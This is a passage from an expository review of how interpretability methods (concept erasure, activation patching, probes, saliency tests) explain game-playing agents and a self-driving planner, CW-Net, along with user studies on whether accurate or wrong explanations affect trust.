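A single image could have hundreds or thousands of these minimal sets, but a few recurred across images. For most of the behaviors studied, such as "correctly recognizes a deer" or "mistakes a truck for something else", ten or fewer sets covered every image of the behavior. Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger ones.

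Some of one network's most common explanations were strange sets of concepts, such as {fairy} and {coal} for satellite images of cropland and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} for ships. The network may really rely on features that resemble these concepts, but Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the linear map may affect how plausible the explanations look. The number of explanations also depended on the erasure method. For correctly recognized cars, the same search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image with one method and 92 with another.

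Erasure can reveal that a cause is missing from the list. If the decision survives the erasure of *every* listed concept, the smallest sufficient set is empty, which shows that the decision depends on something unlisted. Correlation between listed and unlisted concepts can hide this. Suppose braking depends on a direction $u$ for closing speed, and the listed "brake lights" vector $v$ has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Erasing $v$ from the activation $u$ leaves $u - 0.8v$, and braking drops from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If the car stops only above 0.5, it no longer stops, and "brake lights" counts as necessary. Erasing a long list makes this worse. In a space of 512 dimensions, removing 300 independent directions takes away 59% of the squared length of an unrelated one on average, so erasing even arbitrary words may change the decision.

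To keep the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. They present evidence for this in their image classifiers, but it looks doubtful for driving. Suppose a planner brakes for a double-parked van because oncoming traffic blocks the free lane beside it. With only "stopped vehicle" kept, the planner brakes. When "free lane" is restored, it steers around the van, and when "oncoming traffic" is restored as well, it brakes again. Under the assumption, "stopped vehicle" would count as sufficient for braking, even though the oncoming traffic was also part of the reason. Dropping the assumption means testing every combination of the remaining concepts. With a vocabulary of 20, that takes at most about a million runs of the network's last layers, which is feasible when investigating a single stop, but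 with 300 it is infeasible.

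## Interventions inside planners for games and puzzles

Finding out why an agent acted is far easier in a game than on a road. Researchers can pause a game, hide one object and see whether the agent plays differently, and they can repeat this thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can also edit the network's activations without changing the game.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong object

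In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down, each trying to hit a ball past the other's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks that played Pong well. Saliency maps, which highlight what matters most to a network, picked out the ball and both paddles, the same things a human player would watch. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how the opponent played, the networks did no better than random play.

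The agents had apparently been following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent tracks the ball's height with a slight delay, and in 100,000 frames of random play the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. An agent that lines up its own paddle with the opponent's will therefore nearly always be in the right place.

Suppose someone explained such an agent with a vocabulary that included the ball's height but not the opponent's. The ball's height would account for about 99% of the variance in the opponent's height, which the agent follows ($0.996^2 \approx 0.99$). The explanation would look almost complete while naming a cause that the agent ignores. This is the same problem as with the brake lights and closing speed, and the correlation here is so high that ordinary play would hardly ever expose the mistake.

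Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had also built an agent with a concept bottleneck. Its first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and its second computes relations such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree then chooses the action from those relations. When they read the tree's decision in one Pong position, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suspect the opponent's paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on screen.

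The remedy was to remove the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. This works only because the agent bases its decisions entirely on the list. If someone removed the opponent from a list used to explain a trained network, the network would still follow the opponent's paddle, but the explanation could no longer include this.

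The evidence is strongest for the decision tree, which anyone can read. It is less direct for the ordinary networks, because a screen without an opponent is unlike anything in their training, which may explain some of the collapse. A second modified game is a fairer test, because the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite both games when they question whether the saliency maps were faithful.

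### Testing stories based on saliency maps

Saliency maps contain no concepts, but a viewer who sees a bright patch over an object can easily explain the agent's behavior in terms of concepts. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behavior, but only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would refute this.

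Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories with ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which researchers can set the positions of objects. The game then draws the screen from those positions as usual, whereas most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce pictures the game could never show. Changing the game can also cause problems, because a single change, such as moving the player, may alter several things that matter at once. Researchers call this a *fat-hand* intervention.

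The best-known example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall and get the ball behind it, and people often describe them as aiming for the tunnel. In one saliency map, the tunnel was bright. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. The tunnel became brighter when they shifted it right and dimmer when they shifted it left. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

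The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid. Atrey and colleagues thought, from watching the maps, that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames, brightness had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

In the third test, the displayed score was nearly always bright, though a player doesn't seem to need it. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it to zero now and then, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. The brightness of the score hardly changed. So the display affected how the agent played, though few people would include "displayed score" in a list of concepts to explain how an agent moves through a maze. Atrey and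 colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorized a route and used the score to keep its place.

These tests mostly measure whether the saliency map changes as the explanation predicts. The Breakout result therefore undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but doesn't show that the agent never does. A direct test would move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

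### Swapping activity between two runs

Changing the game shows what an agent responds to. To find out which internal activity is responsible, researchers often use *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on one input, the base, and note its output.
2. Run it on a second input, the source, and record the activations at some chosen place in the network.
3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
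4. Compare the two outputs for the base. If they differ, the chosen place carries something that matters to the decision and that differs between the two inputs.

An *interchange intervention* uses the same swap to test a complete explanation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues formalized the approach in 2021. The explanation has to be a small causal model $A$ with named variables, one of which, $V$, supposedly corresponds to the activations $h$ at the chosen place in the network $N$. Researchers then make the same swap in both. If $b$ is the base and $s$ the source, the explanation predicts that

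$$N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b).$$

If this holds for every pair of inputs and every variable in the explanation, the small model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs for which it holds.

Poorly chosen pairs can support a wrong explanation. Suppose the explanation of a Pong agent is that $V$ is the height of the ball and the agent moves toward it. In the base frame the ball is above the agent's paddle, and in the source frame it is below. The explanation predicts that the swap will turn "up" into "down". But if the activations hold the height of the opponent's paddle instead, the swap will have the same effect, because that paddle is level with the ball in both frames. Even thousands of pairs from ordinary play would support the wrong explanation almost perfectly. A frame with the ball low and the opponent's paddle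 high would distinguish the two explanations, and Delfosse and colleagues' game with the motionless opponent could supply such frames.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues also edited the activations of their Sokoban agent, but they used vectors from their probes instead of activations from another run. Their two concepts were the direction in which a box will next leave a square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The agent's activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe could take as input the numbers for one square or for a small patch of squares.

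Probes given a three-by-three patch of squares from the middle layer predicted each of the four box directions with an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The same probes applied to the raw puzzle board scored only 0.40 to 0.42, so most of their accuracy came from the agent's own computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions improved during those steps, as expected if the network was still computing a plan.

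Bush and colleagues also tried other vocabularies, including a planned list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes for "the action in $n$ steps' time" did only slightly better with the agent's activations than with the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The researchers concluded that the agent does not plan in this way, although the result strictly rules out only a list that a linear probe can read. The choice among closely related concepts was less clear, since the direction from which a box will next *arrive* on a square was only a little harder to read than the direction in which one will leave.

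For the interventions, they designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it took the short one. They then added probe vectors to the activations $g_{x,y}$ for particular squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Along the short route, $w_k$ was the vector for "never", meaning that the agent will not step there or no box will leave that square. At the start of the long route, $w_k$ was the vector for that route's direction. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and repeated everything with random vectors of similar size as a control.

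| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better than random vectors, and the plans that Bush and colleagues read from the network afterward also followed the long route. But random vectors still usually succeeded about 30% of the time, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it, and their success rate varied widely from one set to the next. The 56.2% is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without this comparison.

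### What the Sokoban concepts left out

These experiments show that the agent has a plan that researchers can partly read with probes and can also change, but they show much less about how it makes the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a separately trained network of the same design makes its plans, by examining its individual channels and the connections between them. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers. Of these 96 channels, 59 store parts of paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

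The network makes its plan roughly as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short stretches of path next to them.
2. Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, lengthen each stretch by about a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Those that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn, so paths tend to turn only where they can't go on.
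3. Obstacles produce negative values, and the extension kernels pass these back along the path. This erases the last part of a path that has run into a wall, so that another can take its place.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.
5. Further channels pick out the next move at the agent's own square and send it to the output.

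Bush and colleagues had seen signs of a search from both ends in the plans they decoded, but their concepts could not express the steps that produce it. For example, the concept "never" applies both to a square no path has reached and to one where the network tried a path and erased it.

Bush and colleagues' concepts could not express the whole plan, because the box concept records only the *next* push from each square. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and, some moves later, another will cross it going down. The concept has the value "right" until the first box has gone. The network already stores the second push in separate long-term channels, and moves it to short-term ones when the first is over. Until then, a display of the concepts would show the first push correctly but omit the second.

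According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, and its path channels don't represent length. Shorter routes usually connect sooner, so the network usually takes the shorter of two routes, and a person could easily conclude that it chose the route for its length. Using their knowledge of the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to take the longer route. An explanation using a vocabulary that includes "shorter route" but not "connected first" would therefore attribute the choice to the wrong concept.

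Taufeeque and colleagues supported the account with several interventions. In a level with two equally good paths, they deleted the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both paths stayed active. Clearing the stored values of the 59 path channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. When they made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, the network could then solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

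Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing the channels with editing along probe vectors. In 10,000 game positions, they measured how often each kind of edit made the agent take a different move that they had chosen. For box movements, channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe-vector edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's movements support this, but the probe vectors worked nearly as well as the channels for boxes, so there they must have captured much of the real cause.

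The account is unusually detailed, and its main elements reappeared in four other networks, but it is incomplete because 21 channels have no label. The design of the network also helped a great deal, because its channels line up with the board and researchers can see a path in them. Researchers can't start from such a picture when a planner turns a street scene into one long list of numbers.

### Clusters without names in Go

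Both Sokoban studies describe the network in words that a player can follow, but *Prism* does not. It takes an agent trained to play Go on a 7×7 board, sorts the agent's activations from many positions into 64 clusters, and treats each cluster as a concept. A new policy then learns to choose moves using only the index of the current cluster.

In this agent, overriding the concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In half of the positions, at least 80% of the overrides changed the move, while in others the cluster hardly mattered, probably because few good or legal moves were available. An overall figure close to zero would have been surprising, since the cluster is the policy's only input. The experiment confirms that the clusters control the new policy's moves, but it can't show that the original agent, which sees the full board, chose its moves for the same reasons.

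The earlier comparison between concepts is more informative. Relative to how often each concept was active, replacing the moves chosen under C16 with random ones lowered the win rate about eleven times as much as doing the same for C47, the most common concept. A display that ranked concepts by frequency would therefore wrongly put C47 first. No other concept came close to C16, and for three of the others, random moves improved the win rate.

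Win rate against the Go program GnuGo is a doubtful measure of strategy. In another experiment in the same paper, a policy that played one fixed action whatever the position beat GnuGo in 97.2% of games. C16 may be vital for beating this opponent without having much to do with playing Go well.

It would also be hard to give C16 a lasting name. Rerunning the clustering on the same activations with different random starting points produced groupings that agreed only loosely, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings. Someone who found a good description of the positions in C16 might have no matching cluster to apply it to after the next run. The method also failed on Breakout, where the resulting policies played at random. *Prism* attributes this to strategic situations in Breakout not falling into separate types the way they do in Go. Driving is probably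 closer to Breakout in this respect, because it involves a lot of continuous adjustment to speeds and distances.

### Concepts that chess players had no word for

Chess players have built up a rich vocabulary over centuries, but it may not cover everything a strong program knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts outside that vocabulary in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible internal representations.

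AlphaZero searches possible continuations before it moves, which supplies examples without human labeling. Researchers compared the activations along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along an inferior one. They then used convex optimization to find a direction that involves as few units as possible and along which the preferred line consistently scores higher. Each such direction is a candidate concept that distinguishes the better plan in AlphaZero's activations.

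Many of these candidates are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For *teachability*, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that strongly express a concept, and kept the concept only if that network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. For *novelty*, they tested whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than activations from human games.

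Finally, they gave four chess grandmasters positions expressing the surviving concepts. The grandmasters tried to solve them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. This is evidence that people can learn something from such concepts, but four players are too few to measure how much. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition. Examples may also be the most practical way to extend a concept vocabulary for driving. For instance, researchers could show a safety driver a dozen scenes that activate the same unnamed concept in the planner.

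Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero *used* the concept when it chose a particular move. A direction can separate good plans from bad ones and help teach another network without affecting AlphaZero's own decision. To find out whether it does, someone would have to edit the activations along the direction and see whether the move changes, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

The usual chess vocabulary also seems to fit some parts of a network better than others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. They describe the deeper representations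 as "alien". A simpler possibility is that the network has already used the familiar concepts by then and no longer needs them in a form that a probe can read. Either way, a concept display connected to the early layers would look accurate but describe an early stage of the calculation.

### How the choice of edit changes the answer

The results of all these experiments depend on what the researchers substitute for the original activity. In the earlier planner that brakes for a stopped vehicle or a cyclist, removing the "cyclist" activity from a scene with both changes nothing, but adding it to an empty road makes the planner brake. Both results are correct, because the first edit tests whether the cyclist was necessary for braking in that scene and the second tests whether a cyclist is enough to cause it.

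Edited activity may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. Adding a large vector can push activations far outside their usual range, and so can setting them to zero if they are never all zero in normal use. The network's response to such unusual activity may have little to do with the concept. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when testing their path channels by clearing only what a channel had stored from earlier and letting the network recompute its value from the current board. Patching also helps, because the replacement comes from a real run, but it can still create a combination that never occurs, such as activity for a cyclist in a scene from a motorway tunnel.

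In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to choose chess moves after four steps of silent reasoning. At each step, the model feeds a vector of its own activations back in as its next input instead of writing a word. Many researchers assume that a model uses such vectors as a scratchpad when choosing its answer. To test this, Kshirsagar replaced the four vectors in several ways and counted how many of the model's moves were legal in 100 positions, both before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

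| What the model received in place of its four vectors | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same magnitude | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the four steps removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding, to keep the length the same | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

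The test with zeros alone would suggest that the model depends heavily on its silent reasoning, while the test with the fixed vector alone would suggest that it doesn't use the reasoning at all. Kshirsagar's interpretation is that the vectors' content doesn't matter for legality, because even random vectors do no harm, and that zeros are so damaging because the model never receives them in training or normal use. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning with ten times as many positions, removing the steps did worsen performance by a small but statistically reliable amount, while the fixed and random vectors still did no harm.

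This conclusion is convincing for legal moves, but the study provides little evidence about planning. The model found the best move in only about 10% of positions, which Kshirsagar estimates is close to what random legal moves would achieve. If the model was not planning well, replacing its vectors could not make its plans much worse, but a stronger model might well depend on what the vectors contain.

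## Road tests and user studies

The evidence on self-driving cars comes from a few road incidents and from studies of people watching recorded or simulated drives. In the most prominent road test, researchers from MIT and Motional ran CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Their paper appeared in *Nature* on September 2, 2026.

The planner in the car was an earlier experimental version that, according to Tomov, one of the paper's two senior authors, drove competitively but had notable gaps. Those gaps made it a good planner to try the display on, since people most want an explanation when a car does something odd. Because the planner was experimental, the incidents below don't indicate how often a production car would behave this way.

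### How the concepts reach the trajectory scores

According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, CW-Net's concept values feed the planner's final stage, which scores the candidate trajectories. In simplified form, the car follows

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \hat s(\tau, c), \qquad c = g(z),$$

where $z$ stands for the original planner's activations, $g$ is the concept classifier, $c$ holds one number for each concept, and $\hat s$ is the new scorer. A dashboard shows the concept values in real time alongside the planned trajectory.

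So the displayed numbers really do enter the decision, but the highest number need not matter most. Suppose that braking outscores continuing by

$$4\,c_{\text{vehicle}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{intersection}} - 1.5,$$

and that the dashboard shows 0.9 for "near an intersection" and 0.4 for "approaching stopped vehicle". The margin is 0.55, so the car brakes. Without the intersection the margin would be 0.1 and the car would still brake, but without the stopped vehicle it would be −1.05 and the car would drive on. Anyone who reads the dashboard from the top down will credit the intersection.

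A real scorer is more complicated than this weighted sum, so its dashboard is harder to interpret. In simulated tasks, covered in the next section, Rountree and colleagues later found that concepts labeled absent accounted for half or more of the effect on CW-Net's actions.

### The traffic cone

After researchers removed the traffic cone, the car kept stopping, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

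Removing the cone took very little effort and corrected a mistake that an experienced operator had made, but it left several possible causes:

- The planner's activity was like its activity for a real stopped vehicle, and this raised the score of a braking trajectory. This is Tomov's reading.
- The "stopped vehicle" unit was responding to something else at that spot, such as the shape of the road, which often accompanied stopped vehicles in the training data. The unit would then have helped cause the stop, but its label would be wrong about what it had responded to.
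- Another concept tipped the scores toward braking, and "approaching stopped vehicle" was merely the one that people noticed.
- Something outside the planner applied the brakes.

Researchers could test the last two without returning to the track. They could replay the sensor data from one approach, set the "stopped vehicle" unit to its usual value for an empty road, hold the other units fixed, and check whether the wrapped planner still planned a stop. If it didn't, the unit was necessary for the stop. To check the label, they would need other scenes, including some with the same road layout in a different place and some with a real stopped vehicle. Neither Tomov nor MIT News describes a test in which researchers overwrote the unit.

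The Rundown gives the display a more modest role in this incident, as a source of hypotheses that engineers can test. That seems right, because the operator had one wrong hypothesis and the display suggested a better one that nobody would have thought of by looking at an empty road.

### The cyclist

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver naturally assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. On the display, however, the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low. The public accounts together give this sequence of events:

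1. The car's perception system detected the cyclist.
2. The planner did not use this information, because engineers had not configured the experimental version to take cyclists as input.
3. The planner chose a trajectory that would have led to a collision.
4. A backup braking system overrode the trajectory and stopped the car.

MIT News credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing all of this. But according to Tomov and The Rundown, the low reading made the driver more cautious, and later analysis showed that the backup system had braked. Their account is more believable because no concept on the display could have identified the backup system.

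The concept units describe the inputs to the trajectory scores, but the backup system acts after the planner has finished scoring. Adding more concepts would not have solved this problem. Even a unit called "backup braking" could at best have predicted the intervention, because the braking came from a different part of the car. The driver had to infer from the lack of an explanation that something was wrong.

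The incident also contradicts Tomov's description of CW-Net: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." That can be true of braking that the wrapped planner initiates, but the car has other ways to brake. A separate dashboard light could easily show when a backup system has fired, because detecting this doesn't require interpreting a neural network.

Still, this is the better of the two incidents for CW-Net, because the display did not support the obvious but wrong explanation of the planner's behavior, and the driver became more careful for a good reason. However, a low reading can mean either that the planner ignores cyclists or that the concept classifier has failed to recognize one, and The Rundown notes that the researchers' own validation found classification errors.

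The display may also have looked more reliable on the private track than it would in a city. A planner that receives no information about cyclists can still receive information about things that accompany them, such as bike lanes and slow traffic. A concept classifier trained on city driving could learn to predict "close to cyclist" from those. On a city street, the reading might then have been high, which would have reassured the driver even though the car was about to hit a cyclist.

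### The planner that the explanation describes

CW-Net shares the original planner's early layers, and the researchers trained it to mimic that planner so that adding it wouldn't make the car drive worse. Engineers who use the display to look for faults in the *original* planner assume that the two planners make the same decisions for the same reasons.

The evidence for the first half of that assumption is indirect. Tomov reports that when the team compared CW-Net with top driving algorithms, driving capability differed by less than 1%. This suggests that CW-Net drives about as well as they do, but planners with similar benchmark scores can still make different decisions in particular scenes. If the original planner makes a strange stop, the kind people want explained, in one scene out of a thousand, a copy that never makes those stops can still agree with it 99.9% of the time.

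The wrapper can make the same decisions as the original planner for different reasons. If the original planner stopped at the traffic cone because of the road's shape, and the vocabulary had no concept for this, training the wrapper to copy such stops could have caused leakage, with "approaching stopped vehicle" activating on roads of that shape. The phantom vehicle would then exist only in the wrapper. Whether this could happen here depends on training details that neither Tomov nor MIT News gives.

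Tomov's account of the phantom vehicle would be much more convincing if two checks supported it. The first is to run the original planner on the same recording and see whether it also plans to stop. The second is to train a separate probe on the shared activations, without also training it to copy the planner's driving, and see whether the activations contain anything resembling a stopped vehicle.

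### Predicting what the car will do

The researchers' main argument for displays like CW-Net's is that they help people predict what the car will do. Julie Shah, the other senior author, told MIT News that using these systems has "a shaky and unsafe foundation" unless people can rely on them and predict their behavior. Kenny, the lead author, adds that real-time explanations let a team test a system while it is running, instead of wondering why it stopped. A safety driver who knows that the planner is blind to cyclists can slow down or take over earlier, and engineers can fix the fault.

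The team tested prediction in online studies as well as on the track. The Rundown describes two of the online studies. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions, including those about surprising events in the larger study. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither article gives its size.

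Speed and steering make a better comparison than a blank screen, because they also help people predict what a car will do next. But the comparison can't show whether the benefit depended on the planner using the concepts. In the 99-person study, a human was steering in the recordings from public roads. If participants had to predict the movements in those recordings, they were predicting a human driver. A label like "approaching stopped vehicle" would help whether or not the planner used it, because people also brake for stopped vehicles. If they were predicting the planner's choices instead, the result would be stronger evidence for CW-Net, but The Rundown doesn't specify which they predicted.

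A fairer test would include a third group that sees accurate labels for the scene that play no part in the planner's decision. If that group predicted just as well, the benefit would come from describing the road rather than from explaining the decision.

Das and colleagues produced explanations that were useful but revealed nothing about the agent. They trained a network to match situations in two games, Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, with explanations built from expert-written templates. The Connect 4 explanations used five concepts, such as blocking the opponent's win. A typical one recommends a column because it provides "center dominance" and makes three in a row. People who saw the explanations did significantly better at the tasks, so they evidently learned something about the game. But the matching network receives the state of the game before and after a move and no information from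 inside the agent, so two agents that made the same move for entirely different reasons would get the same explanation.

A display that predicts the planner's behavior well may be enough for a safety driver most of the time, even if it shows a correlate of the real cause. But the correlation tends to break in unusual situations, when the driver most needs the display. An engineer needs to know the real cause, because someone who tries to eliminate phantom vehicles when the shape of the road is to blame will spend weeks on the wrong fault.

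According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and a production version would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 meters each second the driver spends reading. The Rundown adds that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes.

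### Explanations that passengers can see are wrong

CW-Net's phantom vehicle raises an awkward question about passengers, because an explanation that is faithful to a mistaken planner will look wrong to anyone who glances out of the window. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured how people react to explanations that don't fit the scene. They made short videos of a self-driving car in a simulator, handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a flat tire at high speed. Each video had three versions with identical driving and different explanations, which appeared on the dashboard and were also audible:

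- an accurate one, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"
- one with the right action and the wrong reason, in which the pedestrian became a cyclist
- one with the wrong action as well, in which the car announced that it was merging right.

Each of the 232 participants watched all three versions of nine scenarios in random order and rated the car after every video. The researchers dropped three of the 27 scenarios from the analysis because the car had driven imperfectly in them.

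| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All differences between columns were statistically significant. The last row surprised the researchers because the driving never changed. In videos where the announced action was wrong, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when that action would have caused a crash.

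The participants may have been reasonable. A clip of 10 to 30 seconds contains little evidence about how well a car drives in general, and a car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may make worse mistakes later. Whether their inference is sound depends on where the explanation comes from. If a separate module writes it, the module may be at fault while the planner is fine, but if it comes from the numbers that determine the trajectory, as in CW-Net, the passenger has learned something about the planner. The safety driver on the track made the same kind of inference about the cyclist and was right.

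The effects may be smaller outside the experiment. Participants saw the same scene three times with different explanations, which makes the wrong ones stand out, and they faced no danger. Their average age was 23.6, and some were students taking part for credit. Their general trust in self-driving cars didn't change measurably over the session, although they felt afterward that they understood the cars' decisions less well. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that companies should perhaps not deploy explanations unless they are confident the explanations are accurate.

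In this study, an explanation is "accurate" if it matches the scene. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and nobody checked them against the inner workings of a planner. For the stop near the cone, this standard would oddly count "stopping for a traffic cone" as accurate, since there was a cone, and "approaching stopped vehicle" as wrong. A company that chose between displays by passenger ratings would probably pick the one that gave the cone as the reason.

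Vaguer explanations could score higher in studies that ask passengers how safe they feel. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) tested abstract and specific explanations on 39 people in a driving simulator, with either few or many errors in the car's perception. Passengers generally felt less safe when specific explanations came with many errors. "Obstacle ahead" is true even if the car has mistaken a cyclist for a cone, so an abstract explanation can hide errors that a specific one would expose. Hiding these errors doesn't make the car safer, and if its perception is poor, passengers who feel uneasy are judging it more accurately than those who feel safe.

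### Wrong explanations that people believe

The errors in Kaufman and colleagues' videos were easy to spot because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Misattribution to a correlated concept is usually harder to spot. When a car brakes for a reason outside its concept list while a stopped vehicle is ahead, the display names the stopped vehicle, which the passenger can see. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which nonexperts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. They also cite a 2021 study led by Kenny as evidence that explanations can increase overreliance.

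Studies outside driving suggest that such errors can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with help from an AI system. Deliberately incorrect or misleading explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. In another experiment, people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them perform worse both with the AI system and afterward, when they worked alone. If this carries over to driving, a safety driver who learns a false rule from a display may keep applying it in a car without one.

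The effect on trust is less consistent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* lists studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and others in which nonsensical or poor explanations lowered it. The system's performance may explain part of the difference. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) gave people classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, with high-fidelity explanations, low-fidelity explanations or none. Explanations never increased the trust people reported, and they reduced it for the best classifier. The study also measured trust by whether people changed their own answers after seeing the classifier's. On this measure, the 76% classifier got the most trust of all when its explanations were good and the most mistrust when they were random. People didn't trust the worst classifier whatever explanation came with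 it.

An experimental planner that drives well but has notable gaps is most like the middle classifier, for which the quality of the explanation most affected what people did. However, random explanations are a mild test because people can often see that they make no sense, whereas an explanation that cites a correlated concept seems plausible even if that concept didn't cause the planner's decision.

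A sensible-looking explanation might mislead people. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), two image classifiers labeled a tow truck as a cab. All six people who saw only the picture and the label rejected the label, but three of another six who also saw a visual explanation accepted it. The paper calls this "clear evidence" that explanations can fool people, but the result is anecdotal, since it comes from only twelve people and one picture that was chosen because it illustrated the problem.

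### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers call an explanation *placebic* if it has the form of a reason but contains no useful information, as in "the car stopped because it had to stop".

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with placebic explanations. In one, on a system that recommended healthy choices, they changed people's reported trust as much as real explanations did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when they saw a placebic explanation than when they saw none. In a third, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

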